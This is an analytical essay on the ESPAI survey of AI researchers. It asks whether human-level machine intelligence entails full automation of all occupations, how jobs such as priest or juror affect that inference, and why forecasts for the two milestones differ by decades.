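Under the aspect reading of ESPAI's clause, respondents ignore the advantage a carer has simply by being human and consider the rest of the job. This is fairly easy to do for a priest, who says Mass at certain hours of the week and does the parish accounts at others. Care is harder to divide, because a home carer may wash an 85-year-old man and ask about his late wife in the same half hour, and he may let her wash him only because they are talking.

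The label experiments suggest a way to divide care work without measuring time. If researchers give an AI reply and a human reply the same label, both or neither receive the bonus *b*, and only their quality is compared. Yin and colleagues in effect made this comparison, and the AI's replies were rated higher. On the aspect reading, machines were therefore already better than ordinary people in 2024 at writing a comforting message to a stranger, although they were no better once the reader knew who had written it.

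The method works only if being comforted can be separated from who does the comforting. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to a critic of AI empathy, argues that the value of empathy does not depend only on what the recipient thinks of the person offering it. A mother's empathy for her child, for example, is valuable whether or not the child believes it is genuine. The paper uses this point against people who dismiss AI because of how users feel about it, but it can also count against machines, because if what matters is that someone really cares, people in the "human" groups of Rubin and colleagues' studies were mistaken when they felt cared for.

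A forecaster has to decide which of these a carer is supposed to provide. If the job is to make people feel comforted, a machine can compete, and the forecaster can ignore any disadvantage it has because it isn't human. But if the job is to provide someone who cares, a machine without feelings fails at the central task, and the forecaster can't ignore that failure without leaving out the main part of the job. ESPAI's clause refers to "aspects of tasks", which suggests that its designers expected something substantial to remain after respondents set the human advantage aside.

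The amount customers would pay for the service without human company roughly indicates which description fits. Suppose a family pays a carer $30 an hour and would pay $24 for a machine that did the washing, cooking and medicines equally well. Human company accounts for a fifth of what they are buying, so it can reasonably be called an aspect of the job. For a nanny, the share might be half. A widower who pays a student to play chess with him every Thursday might pay nothing for a machine, because his phone already plays better chess for free. Treating company as only an aspect of the student's job would imply that the phone has already automated it.

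## Does full capability entail that every occupation can be automated?

The inference from HLMI to FAOL also depends on what counts as part of a job. Set out as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
2. Every occupation is a task or a bundle of tasks.
3. So machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

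The argument infers FAOL from HLMI. Katja Grace made it with little hedging in *Some survey results!* (2017), where she described all occupations as "presumably a subset of all tasks" and wrote that FAOL "is logically required to be before HLMI". In the 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts, the questions about occupations are headed "HLMI via jobs". In a later question, the HLMI group estimates how soon machines will be "vastly better than humans at all professions" after HLMI. The designers apparently assumed that machines with HLMI would already be better at every profession, and that only the size of their lead was in doubt.

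### What a counterexample would need

A counterexample to the inference must be a world in which machines can do every task but some occupation still needs a human. A world in which machines fail at some task does not qualify, because HLMI has not arrived there.

Suppose the Catholic Church never accepts a Mass celebrated by a machine. If celebrating Mass is a task, machines cannot do every task, so neither HLMI nor FAOL can arrive. If it is part of the priest's occupation but not a task, HLMI can arrive without FAOL. Jobs like the priest's are therefore counterexamples to the inference from HLMI to FAOL only if the part that requires a human counts as part of the occupation but not as a task.

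It is easy to describe tasks one way and occupations another by accident, because many acts have two descriptions. In Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in context C", a machine may be able to do X without its counting as Y. For example, it may be able to work out which witness is lying without being able to return a verdict, or cover a hundred metres in eight seconds without being able to win the Olympic final. Someone listing tasks will probably choose the first kind of description, since a laboratory can test it, while someone thinking about occupations is more likely to picture the verdict and the medal. Either kind works if it is used for both tasks and occupations. Machines can do both under the testable descriptions and neither under the official ones.

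A preference for a human can cause the same slip. Suppose a nanny's day consists of ten tasks, and a machine does each one point better on some scale of quality. The parents also value having a human at 15 points. If they add this bonus only when they judge the job as a whole, the machine scores higher on every task but five points lower on the job. If they spread the bonus over the tasks, at 1.5 points each, the machine scores half a point lower on every task, so HLMI has not arrived. If they ignore the bonus, the machine scores higher on every task and on the job.

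The surgeon's licence raises no such difficulty, because it only limits who may operate and is not part of the work.

### Is an occupation a bundle of tasks?

Many economists who study automation accept some version of this premise. A job usually combines several tasks, and an occupation combines jobs with different mixtures of tasks, according to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026). Employers decide which tasks go together, and *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes recent theory in which they weigh the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordinating more people. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) points out that a sequence of *n* tasks can be divided into jobs in 2^(*n*−1) ways, because it has *n* − 1 places where one job could end and the next begin. Three tasks allow four arrangements, and ten allow 512.

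In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu warn against predicting a job's future by counting the tasks that AI can do. They argue that labor markets price jobs rather than tasks, and that separating a task from the rest of a job can be expensive. This is an important objection to many forecasts about the next few years, when machines will do part of a job and people the rest. It matters less for HLMI, because machines that can do every task can take over the whole job without anyone having to separate its tasks.

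Even if machines can do every task in a job for less than a person, they may not do the whole job for less, because passing work between them can add costs. Suppose a job has three steps and a person does each for $6, or $18 in total. Three specialised machines do the steps for $5 each, or $15, but each of the two hand-offs between machines costs $2, which brings the total to $19.

The same can be true of quality. One machine might cook better than any nanny and another might watch a toddler better, but a nanny often has to do both at once.

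Grace's broad sense of "task" covers both cases. If any occupation counts as one complicated task, then so does cooking while watching a toddler, or taking a piece of work through all three steps. HLMI requires machines to be better and cheaper at those tasks too. If "task" is defined more narrowly, the inference also requires that machines can combine their skills about as cheaply and smoothly as a person does. This seems likely if machines are better at everything else, but the definition of HLMI would not guarantee it.

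Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the US think tank EIG, objects to treating a job as a fixed list of tasks to cross off, because the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear. A bookkeeper who no longer has to enter receipts might spend the day advising clients on whether they can afford a second shop. That could keep bookkeepers employed for a long time while machines are good at some tasks and bad at others. It does not create an exception once HLMI arrives, because machines would also be better at the new tasks, such as advising clients.

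### Holding an office

The most serious objection to the premise is that holding an office is a status someone has, not a task they do. A judge is still a judge while asleep, and a clerk does not become one by drafting better judgments than the judge. Searle gives his own position as a professor at Berkeley as an example of a status. A visitor could deliver all his lectures and mark all the essays without holding his chair. If occupations include statuses, even a complete list of their tasks does not fully describe them.

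One reply again uses Grace's broad sense of "task", in which every occupation is a task, so being a juror is a task by definition. This makes the premise true, but machines cannot be jurors, so they cannot do every task. The inference still holds, because this definition makes HLMI harder to reach.

A better reply relies on the exclusion clause. Even if a juror's status is not a task, it is certainly an aspect of the occupation, so the clause tells respondents to ignore it. The argument then needs only the weaker premise that what remains of every occupation after these exclusions is a task or a bundle of tasks, which is much easier to believe.

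This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks the status is the whole job. A constitutional monarch opens hospitals and signs bills, but anyone could cut the ribbon or write the name. If respondents ignore the monarch's status, hardly any work remains, so they should leave the job out of both milestones, as they should with the sitter who keeps dying patients company.

Some statuses are informal, and machines could acquire them without a change in any rule. Searle imagines a group of people who agree that they had better consult Sally before deciding anything, which makes her an authority although no institution has appointed her. The school caretaker whom everyone rings when a pipe bursts has the same kind of status. If a machine fixed the next three burst pipes faster, people would probably start ringing the machine. Informal status tends to follow ability, so it is weak evidence that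 a job will always need a human. A juror's status is formal, so even a machine that judged trials correctly would need a legislature to make it a juror.

### How the exclusion clause decides the matter

Whether the inference holds depends on what respondents ignore for each milestone. Let *T* be the set of aspects they ignore for HLMI and *O* the set they ignore for FAOL. HLMI requires machines to be better at everything outside *T*, and FAOL requires them to be better at every part of every occupation outside *O*. As long as both milestones concern feasibility, HLMI guarantees FAOL if

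*T* ⊆ *O*,

which means that respondents ignore for FAOL everything that they ignore for HLMI. If *T* contains something that *O* does not, machines may fail at exactly that thing, and then HLMI can arrive without FAOL.

Suppose a country has only five occupations: truck driver, bookkeeper, cook, surgeon and full-time juror. Each consists of four tasks, making 20 in all. By 2040, machines do 19 of them better and more cheaply than people. The remaining task is being accepted onto a jury, which the country never lets a machine do. Surgeons also need a licence, which machines cannot hold until parliament changes the law in 2070. The licence is permission to do a surgeon's four tasks, not a fifth task.

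| How respondents read the two milestones | HLMI arrives | FAOL arrives | Does HLMI entail FAOL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the clause and concern feasibility | 2040 (19 of 19 tasks) | 2040 (5 of 5 occupations) | Yes |
| Only HLMI has the clause | 2040 (19 of 19 tasks) | Never (4 of 5 occupations) | No |
| Neither has the clause | Never (19 of 20 tasks) | Never (4 of 5 occupations) | Yes, but one juror blocks both |
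| Both have the clause, but FAOL means adoption | 2040 (19 of 19 tasks) | 2070 at the earliest | No |

When both milestones have the clause, respondents ignore the task of being accepted as a juror. The juror's other three tasks still count, and machines do them better, so all five occupations are automatable in 2040. Respondents who excluded the juror's whole job would have 16 tasks and four occupations, and would reach the same date. They need to treat the juror the same way for both milestones. If the HLMI group dropped the whole job and the FAOL group dropped only the acceptance task, HLMI could arrive while machines were still bad at deliberating, and FAOL would come later.

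If only HLMI has the clause, respondents ignore whether a machine would be accepted as a juror when they consider tasks, but not when they consider occupations. In 2040, for example, machines could do every task that counts while courts still refused to accept them as jurors. This would be a counterexample to the claim that HLMI entails FAOL. A respondent who relied on the later restatement of FAOL, which omits the clause, would have this case in mind.

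Without the clause in either question, the job of juror would keep both milestones from ever being reached. The inference from HLMI to FAOL would still be valid, since there would never be a time when HLMI had arrived and FAOL had not, but neither milestone would be very informative about technology. Even if machines in 2040 could drive, cook, perform surgery and keep the books better than anyone, the correct forecast for both milestones would still be "never".

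If FAOL measures adoption, reaching HLMI doesn't determine when each occupation is automated. That depends on what legislators, employers and customers do. Drivers and bookkeepers might lose their jobs to machines within five years of HLMI, and cooks within ten, but hospitals cannot replace surgeons until the law changes in 2070. FAOL could come later still, because courts would also have to give machines the juror's other three tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that researchers may have had something like this reading in mind. If they expect people to keep AI out of "at least one job employing at least one person", they could consistently date FAOL much later than HLMI.

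ESPAI's definitions of both milestones include the clause and concern feasibility. Under these definitions, HLMI entails FAOL, even for jurors and priests, provided that machines can combine tasks as well as they can do them separately.

### The probability rule

If HLMI entails FAOL, then FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. For example, if HLMI arrives by 2050 in 40 of 100 equally likely futures, FAOL also arrives by 2050 in at least those 40.

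Someone who breaks the rule can accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2050 and FAOL a 20 percent chance, and will trade at those odds. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if HLMI arrives by 2050. The bettor also buys a ticket from the forecaster for 20 cents that pays $1 if FAOL arrives by then, and so starts 30 cents ahead. The bettor keeps the 30 cents if neither milestone arrives, and also if both do, because the two $1 payments cancel out. If only FAOL arrives, the bettor gains $1.30.

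The bettor can lose 70 cents only if HLMI arrives without FAOL, which the entailment rules out. But a forecaster who thinks FAOL requires machines to be legally able to serve as jurors could reasonably accept both trades, because they expect HLMI to arrive without FAOL. So the bet is a sure win only against someone who accepts the entailment.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses guaranteed profits of this kind to score the forecasts of AI models. The rule about entailment is one of its ten checks. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, although scores on some of the checks were only weakly related to accuracy. But adjusting a model's forecasts to remove the contradictions did not make them more accurate. If people are similar, contradictory forecasts are a reason to trust a forecaster less, even if the forecaster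 later removes the contradictions.

The rule applies to averages too. If everyone in a group considers FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by 2050, the group's average probability for FAOL must be at least as high as its average for HLMI. ESPAI asks different people the two questions, so its results cannot show whether any one person's answers break the rule. But ESPAI assigns the questions at random, so the averages of two large groups should follow the rule fairly closely if most researchers accept it.

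Both forecasts must also rest on the same assumptions. Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Suppose that a forecaster gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2050 on that assumption, and sees a 20 percent chance of a disruption that would prevent both milestones. The overall chance of HLMI is then

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

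so the forecaster can give FAOL 40 percent without any contradiction.

### If some job stays human for ever

Forecasters who read FAOL without the clause, or as adoption, have to consider whether some job will always need a human. Suppose that one of them puts the chance of this at 30 percent, and thinks it has nothing to do with how fast machines improve. To keep the example simple, suppose also that if no job stays human, FAOL arrives at the same time as HLMI. Then

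P(FAOL by *t*) = 0.7 × P(HLMI by *t*).

FAOL has a 50 percent chance only once HLMI has a chance of 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71 percent. If the forecaster gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2045 and 71 percent by 2065, the two milestones reach 50 percent 20 years apart. A colleague who agreed on every detail of the technology but remembered the clause would give both a 50 percent chance by 2045.

More generally, if *s* is the probability that at least one job will always be done by humans, the probability of FAOL cannot exceed 1 − *s*.

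| Chance that some job stays human for ever | Highest possible chance of FAOL | Chance of HLMI at which FAOL reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 56% |
| 30% | 70% | 71% |
| 40% | 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | FAOL never reaches 50% |

The gap grows slowly at first and then very fast. Moving from 0 to 10 percent raises the required chance of HLMI by six points, while moving from 40 to 50 percent raises it by 17 points, to 100 percent. At 50 percent or above, FAOL never becomes more likely than not, however good machines become.

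It doesn't take much to get there, because a single job is enough. If ten jobs each had a 7 percent chance of staying human, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

In reality the chances are surely connected, since a society that insists on human judges is also more likely to insist on human jurors. But one confident belief can have the same effect. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the Catholic Church will always exist and never ordain a machine should give FAOL, read without the clause, at most a 10 percent chance. The belief has to include the Church's survival, because if the Church disappeared, the occupation of Catholic priest would disappear too and would no longer prevent FAOL.

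The chance that a job stays reserved for people may also depend on when HLMI arrives. Very rapid progress might frighten legislators into reserving more jobs, while slow progress might let people get used to machines one job at a time. So for any date, the relevant probability is that some job is still closed to machines, given that HLMI has arrived by then.

ESPAI's method is poorly suited to forecasts in which the probability of FAOL levels off below 100 percent. Half of the respondents have to name the year by which FAOL has a 90 percent chance of having arrived. Someone whose probability never rises above 70 percent can only write "never" or invent a very distant date. The curves that researchers fit to the answers also eventually rise to 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the same kind of curve in their own survey, acknowledge that this is not strictly right, since some respondents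 may think that the milestone will never arrive.

### From occupations back to tasks

If FAOL also entailed HLMI, the two milestones would arrive together. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, comes close to this view. He thinks the two questions are so similar that people should in principle give the same prediction for both, and he combines the answers into a single forecast. Grace claims that the entailment holds in only one direction. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) states that HLMI is "logically required to be after" FAOL.

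Grace's position is the stronger one, because many tasks are not part of any occupation. Parents, for example, are not paid to settle arguments between their own children. Machines could be able to do every paid job and still be worse than people at some of these tasks. The difference may be small, however, because the definition of HLMI compares machines with "human workers", which suggests tasks that people do for pay. Almost any task can also become an occupation if someone will pay for it, and some people are already paid to stand in queues for others.

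A machine can also do a job without doing all of its tasks. Electric street lights replaced lamplighters, though they could not climb a ladder or carry a flame. A robot surgeon could be worse than a human at explaining operations but much better at the job overall, because far fewer of its patients die. So automating an occupation doesn't show that machines are better than humans at every task in it. For the tasks they skip or do worse, the evidence would have to come from other settings.

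Grace uses "task" broadly, so the tasks that HLMI requires include being a mathematics researcher. In this sense, "every task" is harder to automate than "every occupation", even though a single task is usually easier than a job. Grace notes that the occupation "math researcher" should take longer to automate than the narrower task of "math research", because the researcher has other things to do as well. Someone who pictures only short, well-defined tasks will find HLMI the easier milestone and may predict that it will arrive first.

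## Do these jobs explain the gap between the survey forecasts?

If respondents excluded the same things from both milestones, their forecasts should put FAOL no later than HLMI. Yet in three consecutive surveys, AI researchers have put it more than sixty years later. Jobs that need a human are an obvious possible explanation. A researcher who thought of translation and coding when reading "every task", but of priests and senators when reading "all occupations", would give a later date for FAOL.

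### The forecasts from 2016 to 2023

The dates below are the years in which each group's average curve reaches 10 or 50 percent. ESPAI assigns the two questions at random, so the groups are comparable.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% | Respondents, HLMI and FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years | 259 and 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years | 461 and 202 |
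| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714 and 774 |

These figures come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues. The journal version gives 2136 for FAOL in the 2016 survey, a difference too small to matter here.

The FAOL date is also much less stable. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved 48 years earlier, while the HLMI date moved 13. One reason may be that opinion about FAOL is divided. When Adamczewski looked at the probabilities that individual respondents' curves gave for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. He found no such split for HLMI. Suppose 45 percent of a group are sure that FAOL will arrive by 2060, and the rest are sure that it will arrive after 2150. The average probability then stays at 45 percent from 2060 to 2150. If a tenth of the group switched to the earlier date, the average would pass 50 percent by 2060 instead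 of after 2150.

All of these forecasts are now out of date. In October 2025 AI Impacts described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon". Many individual forecasters have since shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2030. The gap between the two ESPAI milestones is still worth explaining because it affects how to interpret the survey's dates, including those in future editions.

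Most works that cite the survey don't mention the gap. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six of which gave only HLMI. He combines the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast with a median of 2073, which makes sense if both groups were answering the same question. But if the FAOL group was thinking about jobs like priest, the combined forecast mixes predictions about what technology can do with predictions about whether churches will accept it.

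### A permanent barrier or a long delay

Believing that some job will always need a human limits how high a probability a survey respondent can give to FAOL. This belief should hardly affect the year in which they give FAOL a 10 percent chance, but it should push back the 50 percent year and often leave no 90 percent year.

Half of the respondents named the years themselves, and Adamczewski reports their answers before any curve-fitting. The table compares the median answers with the prediction for an imaginary respondent. This person gives the median answers for HLMI, sees a 30 percent chance that some job will always be done by humans, and otherwise expects both milestones to arrive at the same time. The predictions assume that the chance of HLMI rises in a straight line between the median HLMI answers.

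| Chance of arrival | HLMI, median answer | FAOL, prediction with a 30% chance of a permanent barrier | FAOL, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 7 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 36 years | 70 years |
| 90% | 50 years | Never | 100 years |

The actual survey answers look like a delay of 35 to 50 years at every level of probability. No other assumed chance of a permanent barrier fits them either. The chance would have to be about 87 percent to push the 10 percent date out to 40 years, and then the probability of FAOL would never reach 50 percent.

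Very few respondents wrote "never". The 100 million years that Grace and colleagues entered for each such answer make it possible to estimate how many there were. The mean answer for a 50 percent chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. If half of the 774 respondents, or 387, answered this version of the question, their answers add up to

784,000 × 387 ≈ 303 million years,

which is what three people writing "never" would produce. The same calculation gives about two people for the 10 percent question and four for the 90 percent question. For HLMI, it gives about four people out of twice as many at 90 percent, and none at 50 percent.

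At least 15 percent of this group put the 90 percent date for FAOL 500 or more years away, and a few of them may have typed a large number to mean "never". But a large majority put that date within five centuries, which is inconsistent with giving a permanent barrier more than a 10 percent chance.

Coding "never" as a number did not create the gap. It makes the mean number of years absurd, but the published dates come from averaging probabilities, not years. A person who answers "never" to all three questions adds roughly zero to the average probability in every year, so if 1 percent of respondents do this, they lower the average by at most one percentage point. Grace and colleagues also found that their results did not depend on the exact number they used for "never".

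The fitted curves are a bigger problem for anyone looking for signs of a permanent barrier, because they cannot level off below 100 percent. Adamczewski shows that when a curve cannot match all three of a respondent's answers, it tends to match two closely and miss the 10 or 90 percent answer badly. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. If a respondent answers that the chance will never reach 90 percent, the fitting can therefore erase that answer, which may be the only sign that they believe in a permanent barrier. This makes little difference to the average curve over the years that matter most, but it is a reason to trust the raw answers more on this point.

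The other half of the respondents received fixed years and gave probabilities, and their answers fit the idea of a barrier better. On average they gave HLMI an 18.3 percent chance within ten years and FAOL 6.0 percent. Within twenty years, the figures were 34.7 and 12.3 percent. FAOL was therefore about a third as likely as HLMI at both dates, as it would be if there were a fixed chance that some job stays human forever. But that chance would have to be about two in three. ESPAI assigned people to the two halves at random, so if that belief were so common, many people in the first half should have answered "never".

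Jobs that require a human could still make some FAOL forecasts later. A respondent may expect legislators to take fifty years to allow machine surgeons or judges, and include those years in the forecast. That respondent would be treating FAOL as a question about adoption.

### The last job to go

Grace and colleagues sorted respondents' suggestions for the last occupation to become automatable into the broad job families of the O\*NET database and published the five largest groups.

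| Job family | Answers | Examples that do not obviously need a human | Examples that may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 | Mathematician, programmer | None obvious |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 | Physicist, biologist | Clinical psychologist |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 | Radiologist, pharmacist | Nurse, psychiatrist |
| Management | 49 | Factory manager | Legislator |
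| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 | Graphic designer, technical writer | Athlete, dancer |

The examples are illustrations of what each family contains, not answers that respondents gave. Some also need a licence, which the table ignores.

The largest group, which includes mathematicians and computer scientists, has the weakest claim to need a human. Nobody requires a theorem to come from a person, and a program can be judged by whether it works. Researchers who named these jobs were probably thinking of work they found intellectually hard. They may also have been thinking of themselves, since most of them belong to this group and had just estimated when "AI researcher" would be automatable.

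Clergy belong to the community and social service family, judges to the legal family, and childcare workers to the personal care family. None of these families was in the top five, so each received at most 39 answers. This is mild evidence that few respondents had such jobs in mind. However, the three families together could have received up to 117 answers, more than computing and mathematics did, so the published list does not rule out that a large minority of respondents were thinking about human-required jobs.

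The job families are also too broad to show why respondents gave their answers. The 49 management answers could refer to chief executives, whom respondents might consider hard for AI to match, or to politicians, whom they might think voters will never replace with AI. The 39 arts and sports answers could refer to novelists or sprinters. Even an exact job title would sometimes leave the reason unclear. One person may write "nurse" because robots are clumsy, and another because patients want a human to comfort them.

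The timing estimates are more informative. AI researcher, one of the four occupations that ESPAI names, is a good comparison because the job requires no licence, rite or election, and few people care whether a human does it. In 2023, respondents still dated its automation later than that of any of the survey's 39 narrow tasks, the last of which had a date of 2050, and therefore later than HLMI, which had a date of 2047. Jobs like priest or juror can't explain why respondents gave this ordinary occupation a later date than "every task".

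The forecast for retail salespeople also suggests that respondents didn't count customers' preferences. Some shoppers like to deal with a person, so respondents who counted that preference should have given the job a late date. Instead, respondents expected machines to be able to do it by roughly the mid-2030s.

The estimates for the last occupation also became much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Among respondents who named the years themselves, the average date for a 50 percent chance, excluding the most extreme answers, moved 32 years earlier. The date for FAOL moved 38 years earlier, and the date for AI researcher moved 22 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys. Their release could easily change someone's mind about when machines will do mathematics, but it wasn't evidence that the Catholic Church would ordain a machine. The exact sizes of the changes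 are uncertain because the samples contained different people and the 2022 FAOL group was small.

### Rival explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. They suggest several possible causes in their preprint but keep only some of them in the journal version.

**Adoption.** Respondents may have estimated when machines will take over all jobs instead of when they could. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of a machine. The preprint bases this suggestion partly on question testing. AI Impacts explains that people took the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. This provides some direct evidence that people misread the question this way, though the paper does not report how many did. The early dates for truck drivers and salespeople suggest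 that not everyone made this mistake, since replacing every truck driver would take years after the first good driverless truck.

Another survey result from Grace and colleagues fits this explanation. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gives a median of 19 years until the area reaches human level. This is much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL, so the FAOL answers may reflect something besides technical progress. But a researcher's own area is much narrower than all human work, and neither milestone would be reached until the last areas reached human level.

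**Narrow tasks.** If respondents pictured only short, well-defined tasks, the gap is the extra time they expected machines to need for an occupation's vaguer responsibilities, such as noticing that a project is going wrong. The 2023 answers support this explanation. Respondents gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047, but they gave the survey's hardest narrow task, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem, a 50 percent chance by 2050. If "every task" included that one, HLMI could not reach 50 percent first. The difference is only three years, but it doesn't involve any job that needs a human. The late date for AI researchers also fits, since research consists largely of deciding what to do next.

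Respondents may have thought of tasks as things done at a computer and of occupations as including physical work. This could explain the late date for surgeons, but it doesn't explain the write-in answers well. Electricians, plumbers and builders belong to job families outside the top five, while the two largest families consist mostly of people who do mental work. In 2023, respondents also expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house by 2040, seven years before HLMI.

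**Earlier questions may have made the FAOL forecasts later.** The FAOL group had to consider four occupations and then think of one that would take longest to automate. After that, "all occupations" probably reminded them of the hardest example. Someone asked about "every task" without this exercise may think of typical tasks instead. This would make FAOL forecasts later whether the hardest example was a priest or a mathematician, so it could add to the effect of any of the other explanations.

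**Disruption.** The FAOL group, whose question lacked the no-disruption condition, may have allowed for wars and other disasters. To explain the whole gap, though, the risk would have to be enormous. FAOL had an average probability of 6.0 percent within ten years and HLMI 18.3 percent, so the chance of a disruption that stopped progress would have to be about

1 − 6.0 / 18.3 ≈ 67 percent

within a decade. Few people expect that, and respondents who saw only the FAOL question had no missing condition to notice.

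Of these explanations, the narrow reading of "task" has the best support, because it explains both the late date for AI researchers and the early date for HLMI. Adoption is the next most plausible. Jobs that need a human could contribute to the gap mainly through adoption, if respondents allow years for laws and customs to change. A belief that such jobs will never be open to machines seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

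### An experiment that would decide it

A future survey could settle this by randomly assigning respondents to one of three versions of the FAOL question. The first would keep the present wording. The second would add an instruction next to the final question: "Ignore any part of a job that only a human may do, or that people want only from a human." The third would instead tell respondents to count a job as automatable only if a machine could lawfully hold it and people would accept that.

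If the current wording produces nearly the same answers as telling respondents to ignore human requirements, then respondents already ignore them, and jobs that need a human do not explain the gap. If it produces nearly the same answers as telling respondents to count those requirements, then they already do so. Answers in between would show roughly how much these jobs contribute.

The same survey could test the other explanations by changing one feature at a time.

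| Explanation | Change to the question | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Define feasible as "a laboratory could build it within a year" | FAOL moves earlier |
| Narrow tasks | Say that a whole occupation counts as a task | HLMI moves later |
| Physical work | Limit both milestones to work done at a computer | FAOL moves earlier and the gap shrinks |
| Earlier questions | Ask about FAOL before any single occupation | FAOL moves earlier |
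| Disruption | Add the no-disruption condition to FAOL | FAOL moves earlier |

The samples would not need to be very large if the survey asked for the probability of each milestone within twenty years. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and each version goes to 200 people. The 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two versions is then

1.96 × 30 × √(2/200) ≈ 6 points.

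In 2023, the gap between HLMI and FAOL on this question was 22 points, so the survey could detect a change that closed a third of it. The 2,778 respondents that the 2023 survey had would be enough for all of these versions.

One more group should answer both questions, in random order, and explain any difference between their dates. Their answers would show how many researchers still put FAOL decades after HLMI after seeing both definitions. Those who did could also say whether the last occupation to be automated would take that long because machines would do it badly, the law would forbid it, a machine's work would not count, or people would want a human.

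AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers from the 2023 survey, so this explanation can be partly tested without a new survey. Someone could compare the FAOL dates of respondents who named a priest, politician or athlete with those of respondents who named a mathematician or scientist. If human-required jobs cause the gap, the second group's date should be much closer to 2047.

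## How much human work would remain, and for how long

If respondents forget the exclusion clause, a single job that needs a human, such as a priest's, is enough to rule out FAOL, and millions more would make no further difference. The number of such jobs matters much more to people who live on wages.

### Counting the jobs

Official statistics allow only a rough estimate of how many jobs need a human, because they don't record why a job needs one. The table uses rounded 2024 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counted about 170 million jobs in total. Each row adds a group of workers to the rows above it.

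| Jobs | Workers added | Running total | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy (250,000), judges and hearing officers (45,000), legislators (40,000), athletes (20,000) | 0.36 million | 0.36 million | 0.2% |
| Home health and personal care aides (4.3 million), nursing assistants (1.4 million), childcare workers (1 million) | 6.7 million | 7.1 million | 4% |
| Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals and technicians | 9.5 million | 16.6 million | 10% |

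Clergy, judges, legislators and athletes need a status that machines lack. Care workers' jobs depend mainly on people preferring a human, and health professionals' jobs depend mainly on licences, though a few of the technicians don't need a licence. The clergy figure is particularly uncertain because the bureau's surveys of employers miss many churches. But even if there were twice as many clergy, the first row would still be below half a percent of all jobs.

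Jurors don't appear in the table because jury service isn't employment. The National Center for State Courts estimated in 2007 that state courts swear in about 1.5 million jurors a year. If each serves four days, they serve six million days in total, equal to the work of about 25,000 full-time workers.

The requirements that are hardest to remove therefore protect very few workers. Almost all of the total comes from licences, which legislators can change, and from a preference for human workers, which may weaken as people get used to machines.

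Broader definitions give much larger numbers. Imas estimates that sectors where the human is part of the value, such as education, care and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, or about 29 percent of all jobs. That total includes hospital accountants and restaurant dishwashers, though few customers would notice if machines replaced them.

Counting workers also doesn't show how much of each job needs a human. The imaginary parish priest spent ten of his 50 hours on rites that only he could perform. If that were typical, the rites would amount to full-time work for 50,000 clergy instead of 250,000. A doctor can approve prescription renewals in a tenth of the time it takes to do them. If the same ratio held for all 9.5 million health workers, their licences would protect 950,000 full-time jobs.

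These reductions depend on people wanting as many Masses and medical appointments as they do now. If machines make people much richer, they may want far more human attention than they can afford today.

### Why spending might move towards people

Imas builds his argument on the history of farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Food became cheap, and people can only eat so much, so they spent more of their money on other things. Workers moved to the industries that supplied those things.

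Imas expects AI to do the same to most of what the economy now produces. As machines make goods more cheaply, the same income buys more, so people spend a larger share of it on services such as a good restaurant or an attentive teacher, where the human is part of what they are paying for. Automating these services would remove some of their value, so they also become expensive compared with machine-made goods, which raises their share of spending further.

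Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year on things that machines will eventually make and $10,000 on human services. If machines cut the price of those things by 90 percent, the household can buy the same amount for $5,000 and has $45,000 left. If it spends a third of that on additional human services, their share of its budget rises from 17 percent to 42 percent.

The main evidence is a 2021 study in which the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri examined long-run changes in spending. Structural change is the shift of economies from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Imas reports their estimate that income effects, which are changes in what people buy because they are richer, explain over 75 percent of past structural change. Changes in relative prices explain only about a quarter.

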